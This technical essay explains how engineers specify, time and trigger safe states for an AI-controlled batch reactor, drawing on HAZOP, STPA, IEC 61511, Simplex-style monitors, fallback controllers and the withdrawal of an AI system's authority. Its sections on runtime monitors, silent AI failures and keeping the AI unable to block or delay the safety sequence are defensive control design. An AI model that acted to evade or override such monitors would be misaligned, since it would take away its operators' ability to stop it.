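- *More* or *less*: the valve shuts too fast or too slowly.
- *Out of sequence*: the valve shuts at the wrong point, for example after the cold liquid has already filled the vessel.
- *As well as*: the operator shuts the feed and also the cooling.
- *Other than*: the operator shuts the feed valve of the reactor next door.

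Several of these produce new operating conditions. One is "feed leaking through the bypass", and its exit sequence needs a second valve further up the pipe.

For simpler or less hazardous tasks, Bridges and Marshall reduce the set to two questions: what happens if someone skips the step, and what happens if they do it wrongly? They apply these questions to a refinery's emergency procedure for a cooling-water failure, in which step 2 shuts off the feed to two reactors. If the operator misses one reactor, raw material keeps flowing into a vessel that has already lost its cooling, and the reaction may run away. The review also found that the steps were in the wrong order. Step 2 shut the valves while the feed pump was still running, so even an operator who followed the procedure exactly could damage the pump's seal and start a fire. The team recommended moving step 3, which stopped the pump,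 ahead of step 2.

An ordinary HAZOP can miss such problems because the team has steady operation in mind. Bridges and Marshall give the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion during a start-up killed 15 people in 2005. The plant's review team had judged that a switch warning of a very high liquid level in a column was not critical, because other instruments and the operators' rounds would reveal the problem. But during start-up, operators routinely filled the column above the switch. With hindsight, Bridges and Marshall believe that a team reviewing the start-up procedure would probably have recognised the switch as critical.

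There is some evidence that procedure reviews find problems at other plants too. ExxonMobil developed its own version, with 20 guidewords that include "who", "when" and "how long". Two of its engineers reported in Chemical Processing that 27 of these reviews had produced about 1,200 findings by late 2008, an average of about 44 each. The engineers do not say how many of the findings would have led to an accident.

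### Finding conditions with an analysis of commands

STPA, short for system-theoretic process analysis, starts from the commands that controllers give. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. It then draws the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, the team asks when it would be dangerous:

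- to leave it out;
- to give it;
- to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- to stop it too soon or continue it for too long.

The last step is to work out how each case could arise, including cases in which nothing has broken.

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA, a hazard analysis method, to a robot that carries goods through a warehouse shared with people. The robot travels at up to 2 metres per second and uses a neural network to interpret its surroundings. The analysis found nine unsafe control actions. In one, the robot stops for a person and starts moving again when the network's confidence recovers, even though the person is still only 0.8 metres away. A list of operating conditions for this robot therefore needs an entry for "stopped, confidence recovered, person still close".

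The causes Negri describes add further conditions. Staff may wear yellow vests that were not in the network's training data. New lamps may change the colour of the light, and in his scenario the network's accuracy falls from 98.2 to 91.7 percent over three months without triggering an alarm. The warehouse may also run 50 robots on a system designed for 20, which raises the response delay from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot at full speed travels about 4 centimetres during the shorter delay and 36 during the longer one. As in the Cruise crash, no component has broken in this last scenario.

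For the reactor, STPA would examine the AI system's command "raise the feed rate", which is harmless early in the batch but dangerous when the vessel already holds a lot of unreacted material. A HAZOP team could also find this hazard under "more flow", but STPA leads to it more directly because the team has to ask what information the AI system would need before giving the command, and whether any instrument supplies it.

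Negri says that traditional failure analysis would probably have missed two of the nine unsafe actions, both of which involve the AI perception system. He doesn't compare STPA with a HAZOP of the same robot, so his work isn't evidence that STPA finds more. His safety design was also still in development, and a trial on ten robots had yet to take place. For a plant like the reactor, it is reasonable to use HAZOP for the equipment and procedures and STPA for the AI system's commands.

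### What if the list is incomplete?

All these methods depend on people thinking of each condition in advance, and people will miss some. The reactor example has only four variables. A plant with 20 variables that can each take two values has more than a million combinations (2²⁰). Negri argues that traditional safety standards assume engineers can list all the faults of a system, and that this assumption fails for robots controlled by machine learning.

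A learned controller can also run a process under conditions that no operator would choose. Suppose the reactor's AI system learns to make more product by feeding quickly with the cooling valve 98 percent open. The temperature stays at 80 °C, and the reactor is classified in the table as "feeding, full cooling". The exit sequence for that row opens the cooling valve fully, but this adds almost no cooling because the valve is already nearly open. Nobody thought to list a reactor with no spare cooling, because an experienced operator would have kept some in reserve.

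Engineers cannot answer this objection by making the list longer. They can, however, make the plant depend less on the list being complete.

#### A narrow operating envelope

Engineers can restrict the AI system to an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which it is allowed to control the equipment. For the reactor, the AI system might be allowed to act only during feeding and finishing, with full cooling available, the mixture below 85 °C and at most 250 MJ of unreacted heat. By the calculation in the previous section, shutting the feed under these conditions keeps the mixture below 110 °C even if the cooling fails. This holds for every combination of feed rate and valve position inside the envelope, including unforeseen ones. With the cooling valve 98 percent open, for example, the mixture would still stay below 110 °C, provided the unreacted heat was within the limit.

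The envelope also shortens the list, from 111 combinations to 51 if the AI system is connected only during feeding and finishing with full cooling. The conventional automation has to enforce these limits, because an AI system that is wrong about the process may also be wrong about whether it is inside the envelope.

An envelope protects only against changes in the quantities that define it. The envelope for Negri's robot limits its speed, the number of robots in a zone and the brightness of the light, but not the colour of the light or the clothes people wear. The new lamps and the yellow vests would therefore degrade the robot's perception while it was still inside its envelope. Similarly, a contaminated batch of raw material that released more heat than usual would make the estimate of unreacted heat too low while the reactor was still inside its own envelope.

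#### A default exit

Engineers can also define a default exit sequence for any condition that matches no entry on the list. State models already have something similar. A PackML machine can enter its "aborting" state at any time, which brings it to a rapid safe stop. For the reactor, the natural default is the sequence for feeding with full cooling, which disconnects the AI system, shuts the feed, opens the cooling fully and keeps the stirrer running.

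Engineers then have to check the default against every row of the table, because it may be harmful in some conditions. Here, "keep stirring" could release a burst of heat during a restart and could kill someone inside the vessel to clean it. People start both phases deliberately, so the plant can require them to turn a key that locks out the default and selects the right sequence. If the default were harmful in a condition that could arise unnoticed, the engineers would have to choose another default or change the equipment.

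A default also needs a trigger. An AI system's own confidence is a poor trigger, because one of Negri's nine unsafe actions is a confident but wrong reading of an unfamiliar scene. Simple measurements work better, such as a temperature above 85 °C or a flow that doesn't match the valve's position. In Negri's proposal, a separate monitor watches for unusual inputs and failing sensors, and the robot then has to slow to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds. This is gentler than an emergency stop, so false alarms disrupt work less. Slowing down makes a robot less dangerous, but a reactor full of unreacted material doesn't become safe just because the AI system acts more slowly.

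#### Procedures based on symptoms

The nuclear industry faced the same objection after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, and the reactor was losing cooling water. One instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Emergency procedures were then organised by event. Operators had to diagnose the accident before they could follow the procedure for it, which did not help if the diagnosis was wrong or no procedure covered the accident.

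US plants then introduced symptom-based procedures, in which operators check a short list of functions the reactor needs in any accident, such as stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core and keeping enough water in the system. If a function is failing, they restore it without first having to find out why. Plants also kept procedures for specific events, because a tailored response is usually better when the diagnosis is clear.

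An operator could check the batch reactor's functions by asking whether raw material is still flowing in, whether heat is leaving the vessel faster than the reaction produces it, whether the mixture is moving and whether anyone is nearby. If the temperature were rising with the feed shut and the cooling open, the operator would add cold liquid, whether the cause was a blocked pipe, a bad command from the AI system or something nobody had listed.

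This works only if operators can see the symptoms in time. The control room needs a separate display of unreacted heat, calculated without the AI system, because temperature does not reveal it. Even if operators do not know what went wrong, they still need to know the phase, because a motionless mixture is dangerous during feeding but is the safer condition during a restart.

Symptom-based procedures require less foresight than a list of conditions, because a plant has far fewer essential functions than possible accidents. But the list is still needed. The operator can use the cold liquid only if it is already there, and the engineers would have provided it because "feeding, no cooling" was on their list. When the plant later enters a condition nobody foresaw, the engineers can add it to the list and check whether any existing exit sequence would have worked.

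## How a safe state is specified and timed for one condition

A row such as "shut the feed, run in cold liquid, keep stirring" summarizes the response, but an engineer building the sequence also needs to know which thermometer triggers it, how much liquid to store and how quickly the liquid must arrive. Feeding without cooling is the reactor's most urgent condition, so it is a good test of what a full entry must contain.

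The entry has to work for the batch with 450 MJ of unreacted heat. An operating envelope with a 250 MJ limit would normally prevent such a batch, but the safety function may have to act when the envelope has failed.

### The entry, field by field

IEC 61511 lists what a safety requirements specification must contain. The 2003 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards has 27 items, and the current text has 29, according to a podcast on the standard by the safety consultancy Kenexis. The set of standards that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contains the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment. Here is a first draft of the reactor's entry, with the items it answers:

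| Field | Entry for "feeding or finishing, no cooling" | Item in IEC 61511 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and measurement | 90 °C on the safety system's own thermometer | Process measurements and trip points |
| Exit sequence | Disconnect the AI system, sound the alarm, shut the feed, run in 2,300 kg of cold liquid, keep stirring | Output actions and what counts as success |
| Final positions | Feed and outlet valves shut, cold-liquid and cooling valves open, stirrer on | Definition of the safe state |
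| Utilities | Backup power for the stirrer for two hours, cold liquid at 20 °C or below | Whether each device trips by gaining or losing power |
| Time allowed | 11 minutes from the trip point | Response time |
| Restart | Manual reset, mixture between 78 and 82 °C, cooling proven, unreacted heat below 250 MJ | Reset and restart |
| Responsible person | Process safety engineer for the entry, shift supervisor for the restart | None |

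The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2003), the guidance volume to the standard, advises setting the trip point outside the normal operating range and below the dangerous value, with an allowance for measurement error and slow equipment. It also recommends describing a safe state by the flows that start or stop, the valves that open or close, and the state of pumps and stirrers, along with any order these steps must follow, so an entry such as "Reactor made safe" would be too vague.

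"Shut the feed" is also too vague. According to the guidance, cutting a steam flow to below 10 percent within a minute may be enough in one process, while another needs a tight seal within seconds. Suppose the reactor's feed normally brings in material that releases 300 kilowatts (kW). Its valve has to seal tightly, because a 5 percent leak would add 15 kW, or 54 megajoules in an hour, enough to warm the original mixture by more than 5 degrees.

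The worst batch determines how much cold liquid is needed. Suppose the unreacted material can still release 450 MJ when the feed valve closes, with the mixture at about 91 °C. Without cooling, the mixture would reach 91 + 45 = 136 °C. To hold it at 100 °C, the liquid has to absorb the heat of the last 36 degrees, which at 10 MJ per degree is 360 MJ. If the liquid, like the mixture, takes 2 kJ to warm one kilogram by one degree, each kilogram absorbs 160 kJ warming from 20 to 100 °C. The reactor therefore needs 360,000 ÷ 160 = 2,250 kg, plus a little in reserve, and the vessel must have room for it.

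Gravity can deliver the liquid and springs can move the valves, so only the stirrer needs electricity to stay in its safe condition. For such equipment, IEC 61511 requires a backup power supply and a way to detect lost power or a broken circuit.

The entry sets a minimum temperature for restart as well as a maximum, because raw material builds up in a cold mixture. ioMosaic (2021), a process safety consultancy, describes a plant that had made hundreds of batches without trouble. One batch overheated to almost 50 °C early in the feed, so the operators stopped the feed, cooled the batch to 25 °C, which was too cold, and resumed feeding. By the end of the feed, the available cooling could no longer control the temperature, and the reactor exploded. Its top landed about 150 metres away, but nobody was hurt. The standard also requires the process to stay in its safe state until someone resets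 it, unless the specification states otherwise.

IEC 61511 has no item for the last field. IEC (2017) leaves the choice of who carries out the requirements to safety planning and national regulations, so the plant has to fill in the name itself.

The standard requires the specification to state what is expected to trigger each safety function, and how often. When an AI system runs the reactor, the listed causes should include the AI system as well as pump failures and stuck valves.

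Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a member of the IEC 61511 committee, would dislike a form like this if engineers filled in all 29 items for every safety function. He calls such specifications "junk" because they repeat the same numbers in many places and soon become inconsistent. He prefers general requirements for the whole plant, a data sheet for each device and a diagram that links causes to actions. His company sells software for this purpose, but his complaint is fair, and the guidance volume also allows a specification to consist of several documents. The entry for an operating condition can stay short if it contains only what is specific to that condition and refers to shared documents for details such as test intervals and repair times.

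### When the clock starts

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 introduced process safety time, the time from a failure to the hazardous event if nothing is done. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a note in that edition describes it as a property of the process alone, so better valves cannot lengthen it.

Suppose the reactor's cooling-water pump fails while the reaction is releasing 300 kW. At 10 MJ (10,000 kJ) per degree, the mixture warms by:

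300 kJ/s ÷ 10,000 kJ/K = 0.03 K per second = 1.8 K per minute

Warming from 80 to 110 °C takes 30 ÷ 1.8 = 16.7 minutes, which is the process safety time. The safety function does not start until the thermometer reads 90 °C, 5.6 minutes into the warming, so 20 ÷ 1.8 = 11.1 minutes remain for it to act.

Marszal uses a similar cooling failure to argue that the standard's wording misleads designers. It calls for a response within the process safety time, but part of that time passes before the safety function can detect a problem. He said in January 2025 that the committee planned to introduce "maximum equipment response time", which starts at the trip point. Other authors already measure from the trip point but still use the term "process safety time", as Dearden (2022) does explicitly in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for the British Institute of Measurement and Control. Definitions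 can also differ on when the period ends. In IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, it ends when the protective action has to be complete, according to the definition quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*. An engineer who took 16.7 minutes from one document and used it as the time after the trip would overstate the reactor's margin by half.

For the entry, the condition to meet is:

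sensing + logic + valve travel + process response < time from trip point to limit

Sensing takes 30 seconds because the reactor's thermometer sits in a thermowell, a metal sleeve that protects it from the mixture and has to warm up first. The logic takes 1 second and the valves take 10. Kenexis's rule of thumb is that a valve moves about an inch (2.5 cm) per second, so 10 seconds would suit a ten-inch valve. The quench, a rush of cold liquid, then needs 4 minutes to flow in, mix and stop the temperature rise.

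30 + 1 + 10 + 240 = 281 seconds, or 4 minutes 41 seconds

During this time the mixture warms by another 8.4 degrees and peaks at about 98 °C. An error in the trip setting reduces the margin. If the thermometer reads one degree low, the function trips at 91 °C and has 33 fewer seconds to act.

Marszal insists that engineers also state the time for each component, because the valve's supplier needs to know that the valve must close in 10 seconds and can't work that out from the total of 281 seconds.

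### How much margin is enough

Many engineers want the response to take no more than half the available time. The reactor's response meets that limit, taking 281 of the 667 seconds, or 42 percent. Marszal says the only requirement is that the function finish in time.

Dearden treats the margin as an allowance for equipment slowing with age. Valves stick, seals swell and deposits build up on thermowells, so a function that is fast when new may be slow ten years later. The equipment must still meet the time limit at the end of its service period, just before it is restored to as-new condition. By his calculation, the 50 percent rule allows for a response that slows by about 7 percent a year, compounded over ten years. That is generous for a clean electrical switch but may be too little for a valve in a sticky liquid. Where plants have no data of their own, he suggests 0.5 percent a year for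 equipment with no expected slowing, 2 percent for valves and sensors in clean service, and 7 percent where fouling is possible. He offers these values "for want of anything better" and tells plants to replace them with measurements from their own tests.

### Why a constant heating rate is optimistic

The 11 minutes was calculated for a reaction that keeps releasing 300 kW as the mixture warms, but real reactions speed up. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from the British safety regulator HSE, gives a rough rule that the rate of heat generation doubles with every 10 °C rise. By this rule, a reaction that releases 300 kW at 80 °C would release 600 kW at 90 °C and 1,200 kW at 100 °C.

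Chemical engineers have a formula for how long a runaway takes to develop when no heat escapes. IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar*, from the chemical engineers' institution, gives it as:

time to maximum rate = (c × R × T²) ÷ (q × E)

Here c is the heat capacity, R the gas constant, T the starting temperature in kelvin, q the heat release rate at the start and E the activation energy, which describes how strongly the reaction responds to temperature. Because the heat release rate doubles every 10 degrees, R × T² ÷ E is about 14.4 degrees. At 1.8 degrees per minute, the time from 80 °C is therefore 14.4 ÷ 1.8 = 8.0 minutes.

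The same assumption gives the time between any two temperatures. Since the reaction runs twice as fast at 90 °C and eight times as fast at 110 °C, the last stretch, from 90 °C to 110 °C, takes 8.0 × (1/2 − 1/8) = 3.0 minutes.

| Stretch | Constant 300 kW | Doubling every 10 °C |
|---|---|---|
| From pump failure at 80 °C to 110 °C | 16.7 min | 7.0 min |
| From the trip at 90 °C to 110 °C | 11.1 min | 3.0 min |

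The response takes 4 minutes 41 seconds, so a function that seemed to have more than six minutes to spare would act too late.

The doubling rule errs the other way for this batch, because the reaction uses up its raw material. If the rate also falls in proportion to what is left, the last stretch takes about 4 minutes, which is still too short. A plant would have to measure the real figure by letting a small sample react in an insulated test vessel. It would also have to test higher temperatures, because the main reaction may heat the batch enough to start a second, decomposition reaction, as Purdue University describes.

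Runaway reactions also have a time of no return, the term IChemE uses for the moment after which even a restored cooling system can no longer cool the reactor. An emergency measure has to take effect before then. If the reactor's cooling can remove at most 600 kW, that moment comes at 90 °C, 4 minutes after the pump fails. Restarting the pump in the fifth minute would be too late, so the exit sequence must not wait for the pump.

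The draft entry needs a better trigger. Lowering the trip to 85 °C would help little, because the doubling rule then leaves 280 seconds and the response takes 281. A flow meter on the cooling water would start the response at 80 °C, when 421 seconds are available. If the meter reacts in 5 seconds, the whole response takes 256 seconds. That would fail the 50 percent rule but satisfy Dearden's method in clean service, where slowing by 2 percent a year would lengthen the response to about 313 seconds after ten years. With fouling, the response would slow by 7 percent a year and reach 516 seconds, so the plant would have to restore the equipment after five years instead of ten.

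The temperature trip has to stay, because a flow meter would not detect that the cooling water had arrived warm. For that trip to work in time too, the engineers have to make the cold liquid take effect in about two minutes, for example by using a wider pipe.

### Safe states that are unsafe together

A safe state that protects against one hazard can create another when a second safety function acts at the same time. IEC 61511 requires the specification to identify such cases. Its examples are an overloaded emergency storage tank and several vessels venting to one flare (a stack that burns off waste gas).

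Suppose ten reactors share a tank with 5,000 kg of cold liquid, which is enough for two of them. If a power cut stops the cooling on all ten and each receives 500 kg, a batch on course for 136 °C would still reach about 125 °C. All ten reactors would exceed their limit, even though each reactor's entry would be correct by itself. The plant needs a bigger tank, separate tanks or an interlock that prevents more than two reactors from holding a dangerous amount of unreacted material at the same time.

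Two safety functions on the same reactor can also send a valve opposite commands. Overfill protection would close every inlet, while overheating protection would open the cold-liquid valve. It is better to prevent this conflict by keeping room in the vessel for the cold liquid from the start than to give overheating protection priority in the logic.

In a later episode of the Kenexis podcast, Marszal says he has seen only a handful of cases in which a safety function might create a new hazard. But he also says that hazard reviews usually examine one deviation at a time and rarely consider combinations, so reviewers may have missed other cases. He recommends adding a checklist question so that the team considers what each of the safety system's outputs does to the process and which other action would then become dangerous.

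### When the safety system itself fails

The safety system's own thermometer can break too, leaving the plant without its protection. Shutting everything down in response may not be safe. The HSE warns that when a powder drier shuts down, for example, its insulation can hold the heat for a long time, and residues inside may start to decompose.

When a plant detects a dangerous fault in a safety function that acts only on demand, IEC 61511 allows it either to take a specified action to reach a safe state or to keep running during the repair. If the function has no spare channel, the plant may keep running only with additional measures that reduce the risk at least as much as the healthy function did. If the repair takes longer than the reliability calculation assumed, the plant must take the specified action. According to Marszal, almost everyone assumes 72 hours. The plant may not keep running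 if the faulty function acts continuously and has no spare channel.

Marszal's favourite example is the refinery unit that burns toxic hydrogen sulphide to make sulphur. Many refineries add pure oxygen to the air so the unit can process more gas. Too much oxygen can set fire to the catalyst, so a high-temperature trip guards against this. If the trip's thermometer fails, stopping the unit may force the whole refinery to cut production or shut down, but continuing with added oxygen is dangerous. He recommends shutting off the pure oxygen and running on air until the thermometer is repaired, which reduces output but removes most of the hazard.

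The same approach works for the batch reactor. Suppose the safety thermometer fails during feeding while the cooling still works. Running in the cold liquid would spoil the batch and empty a tank that other reactors may need. Continuing to feed would let the AI system add raw material without the protection of a temperature trip. The engineers can instead specify that the AI system is disconnected, the feed closes and the normal cooling continues. A batch with 450 MJ left then has to react away 150 MJ before it could survive a cooling failure at 80 °C unaided. This takes about ten minutes if the reaction slows in proportion to what remains, and the flow trip still protects the batch during that time.

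A half-measure like this can become an excuse to protect production, and the cost of a stoppage clearly influences the decision in Marszal's example. The plant should therefore set the response, the time limit and the extra measures in the specification, before anyone is under pressure to keep running. If the response depends on an operator acting on an alarm, that alarm is part of the safety system under the standard and has to be independent of the basic control system.

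### Keeping the AI system out of the entry

The trigger needs instruments separate from the AI system. The system already estimates the reactor's temperature and unreacted heat, and using those estimates would save the cost of extra instruments, but one fault could then both cause the hazard and hide it. The guidance volume from the Bureau of Indian Standards gives the same warning about shared sensors.

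An AI system can produce the same result without a broken instrument. If it underestimates the unreacted heat, it will raise the feed rate, and a trip based on that estimate will not activate. A second copy of the model would probably make the same mistake. Primatech notes that even an ordinary backup controller does not count as independent of the main one, because a common cause can disable both.

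The safety function's own sensors, logic and valves therefore have to work whatever the basic control system is doing, as Kenexis' *Safety Instrumented Systems Engineering Handbook* (2017) states. On the reactor, the AI system can adjust one feed valve while the safety function closes another further up the pipe. If the two have to share the cooling valve, the safety function needs to cut the air or power at the valve, so that no command from the AI system can hold it in place. IEC 61511 also normally requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the safety system's logic.

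These rules predate AI controllers, and applying them to an AI system is an inference from its place in or above the basic control system. The third edition of IEC 61508 may bring more specific rules. An IEC draft clarifies how the standard's scope treats AI, but publication is not expected until early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

An AI system can receive information from the safety system and still be independent of it. The guidance allows safety sensors to send a copy of their signal to the basic control system through an isolator, so that software can compare the safety and control readings and detect a drifting thermometer. The AI system may detect trouble minutes before a fixed trip point is reached, so engineers can let it send the safety system one kind of signal, a command to start the exit sequence early. It must not be able to block or delay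 the sequence or move the trip point. Every early start also counts towards the number of times the safety function has to act, and an AI system that raised false alarms every week would soon wear out the valves and frustrate the operators.

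## How control passes from the AI system to the safe state

Every exit sequence for the example reactor begins by disconnecting the AI system. The plant therefore needs something that decides when to disconnect it and another controller ready to run the valves, because the mixture keeps reacting whatever happens to the software.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers usually transfer control with the Simplex architecture, which combines a controller that performs well but has not been proved safe, a simple controller that has been verified, and a monitor that watches the equipment and decides which controller runs it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports that the architecture was first proposed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, and that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system.

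On the reactor, the AI system is the unproven controller, and the fallback is an ordinary temperature loop that can also shut the feed. The fallback makes less product and uses more cooling water, but this doesn't matter much. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the two controllers need not do the same job, since the simple one only has to keep the equipment safe or bring it back to safety. A second copy of the AI system would be a poor fallback because both copies would share any design mistake, which is the reason *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives for pairing different algorithms or sensors.

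Choosing a better AI system is unlikely to remove the need for a fallback soon, at least in robotics. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) judged 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. A language model made most of these judgements, although the team checked its reliability against human experts.

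*Runtime assurance* is the broader name for systems that check a controller's commands during operation and override them if necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one that F-16 fighter jets have carried since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 (5,200 to 2,400 metres) in less than 10 seconds. He did not respond to cockpit warnings or his instructor's radio calls. The system then automatically rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground.

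The unreliable controller in this case was a person. The system only compared the aircraft's path with the terrain, so it did not have to diagnose what was wrong with him. A monitor can work the same way with an AI system, so engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time someone retrains the model. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

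The reactor keeps its separate safety instrumented system even when it has a monitor and fallback controller. Unless the plant builds the monitor and fallback controller to IEC 61511, they are part of the basic control system and do not count as safety-rated protection.

### The recoverable set

The monitor's main task is to check whether the fallback controller can still bring the equipment to a safe state without crossing a limit on the way. The states from which this is possible make up the recoverable set.

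Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is within its limits, but no driver could stop it in time. A car is recoverable only if its stopping distance is shorter than the distance to the wall:

speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) < distance to the wall

If the car can slow by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 125 metres to stop from that speed.

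The reactor's recoverable set depends on what the fallback controller can reliably do. If it can only shut off the feed, the batch is recoverable only when its peak temperature without cooling, calculated as before, stays below 110 °C.

If the cooling also works, the fallback controller can recover the batch as long as full cooling removes heat faster than the reaction produces it. With the figures from the previous section, this requires the mixture to be below 90 °C.

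The batch whose unreacted material can still release 450 MJ of heat fails the condition for shutting the feed alone, but at 80 °C it meets the condition that applies while the cooling works. If the cooling pump stops, the batch immediately leaves the fallback controller's recoverable set, even though it is still at 80 °C, and only the cold liquid can then make it safe.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in driverless cars. Losing road grip changes what the car can do but not where the obstacles are. The review finds that designers mostly handle internal faults by reacting after they appear. For uncertain behaviour by other drivers, designers increasingly plan ahead so that the car has a way out whichever way the other driver turns. Limiting the reactor to 250 MJ of unreacted heat and 85 °C applies planning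 ahead to an internal fault, because the batch then survives whether or not the pump fails.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance or test each state as it arises. Calculating the set in advance makes checking quick, but for complicated equipment the calculation is often too difficult, or so cautious that it rules out many safe states. Otherwise, the monitor can simulate the fallback controller's response every few seconds, starting from current conditions. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these simulations become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

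### Why the switch has to act early

Suppose the AI system wrongly closes the cooling valve while the 450 MJ batch is at 80 °C. After 4 minutes the mixture reaches 90 °C, and reopening the valve no longer stops the temperature rise. Switching controllers takes 41 seconds, the sum of the thermometer, logic and valve delays from the previous section. The switch therefore has to start by the time the mixture reaches about 87.7 °C, which is 3 minutes 20 seconds after the valve closed.

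A monitor set to switch at 105 °C would act before the 110 °C limit but leave the fallback controller far too little time to respond. Switching at 85 °C, the edge of the operating envelope, is better because it leaves about a minute to spare.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives a similar example for a warehouse robot. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot travels 0.3 metres before its brakes respond and another 0.45 metres while braking. With a safety margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. If something blocks its view and it can confirm only 0.8 metres, the monitor has to reject the movement, however confident the AI system is. Because Or runs a company in this field, he has a commercial interest in such checks, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

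Switching too early also causes problems. While developing the F-16 system, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on these flights, they decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds left. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

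### A test on a real robot

How early the AI system must hand over control depends on how well the engineers' model matches the equipment. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, tested this on a small delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Every 0.05 seconds, their monitor predicted where the current command would take the robot and checked whether a fallback controller could recover it from there. They then deliberately caused faults, for example by reversing the steering commands.

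In a simulation that used the same equations as the monitor, looking a single step ahead was enough. Over 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The results were much worse in a more detailed simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and worse again on the physical robot:

| How far the monitor looked ahead | Largest deviation, detailed simulation | Largest deviation, physical robot |
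|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The mathematical safety proof was correct for the equations but did not cover the slipping wheels. A plant that relied on the detailed simulation would have chosen 0.5 seconds, a setting at which the physical robot broke the limit three times. At 0.75 seconds, the robot had no violations in 70 interventions. This is encouraging, but a failure rate of about 4 percent could still produce that result by chance.

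The team also let a neural network drive the robot along an urban test track, with the monitor looking 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The monitor's checks took at most 4 milliseconds, so computing power was not an obstacle. However, the safety calculation tracked only the robot's distance from the path and its heading. A reactor has more quantities to track, and some of them, such as the heat that unreacted material could still release, are estimates.

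### A hazard, a fault or a withdrawal of authority

A plant can have three different reasons for taking control away from an AI system:

- A *hazard* is present, for example because the mixture is overheating. The AI system may be working perfectly.
- The AI system has a *fault*. It may have stopped sending commands, or it may be sending wrong ones while the reactor is still at 80 °C.
- Someone *withdraws its authority*. The mixture is at 80 °C and the AI system works, but it may no longer act, perhaps because its approval has expired or a security team suspects an intrusion.

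Gill-Lakhowal points out in *Physical AI Safety* (Automation World, 2026) that even a safe action can be unauthorized. A monitor that checks only for danger would let an unauthorized AI system keep running a reactor as long as it did so safely.

Of the conditions that should trigger the safe state, faults are the hardest to detect. When an AI system acts confidently on a false picture of the world while all its software keeps running, Or calls this a "silent failure". In his warehouse example, the robot's map is out of date. The instruction to fetch a pallet passes as harmless and the motor controller accepts the speed command, so neither check catches the mistake. The monitor has to check separately whether the information behind the command is still reliable. On the reactor, it could compare the heat the cooling water removes with the heat implied by the AI system's estimate.

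The reason for the switch also determines how much time there is. A hazard may leave only seconds, so the safety functions must act by themselves. Withdrawing the AI system's authority usually leaves time to choose a better moment to enter the safe state, such as the end of a feeding step. The AI system doesn't have to stay in control until then, because the fallback controller can finish the step. If the security team suspects an intrusion, handing the step to the fallback controller is the only sensible choice.

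The withdrawal of an AI system can also last much longer than a repair. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes rules for city equipment under which a duty engineer may suspend an AI system for up to 4 hours, a municipal controller for 72 hours and a civic board for 30 days. In each case, a fallback that engineers have already tested takes over. For traffic lights, this is a fixed timetable with a walk signal in every cycle. In a simulation using synthetic data, the fallback cut the median wait for pedestrians from 90 to 56 seconds and delayed vehicles by an average of 6 seconds. A city cannot switch off its traffic lights for a month the way a plant can shut down a reactor, so the fallback for a long withdrawal has to provide the service as well as keep people safe.

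### Actions stopped halfway

Gill-Lakhowal warns that stopping a physical action midway can create risks. A robot arm that stops while lifting a part leaves the part hanging, when it would be safer on the shelf where it started or on the bench where it was going.

Control commands can have the same problem. Suppose the reactor's AI system starts to raise production from 300 to 360 kW of heat by increasing the feed first and the cooling a few seconds later. Completing or undoing the change would be safe, but if someone disconnects the AI system between the two commands, the feed stays high and the cooling stays low. Once the extra material reacts, the mixture gains 60 kW of heat, warms by 0.36 °C per minute, and reaches 85 °C in about 14 minutes.

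Engineers can avoid this problem by making the AI system send both values together, so that the conventional controls accept either both or neither. For longer actions, they have to decide in advance whether the fallback controller should finish, reverse or hold, and the right choice may change partway through the action. The controller should finish adding the cold liquid, for example, because half the required amount could leave the batch on course to exceed its limit. But finishing can also be the wrong choice, as it was when the Cruise car in San Francisco finished pulling over with a person underneath it.

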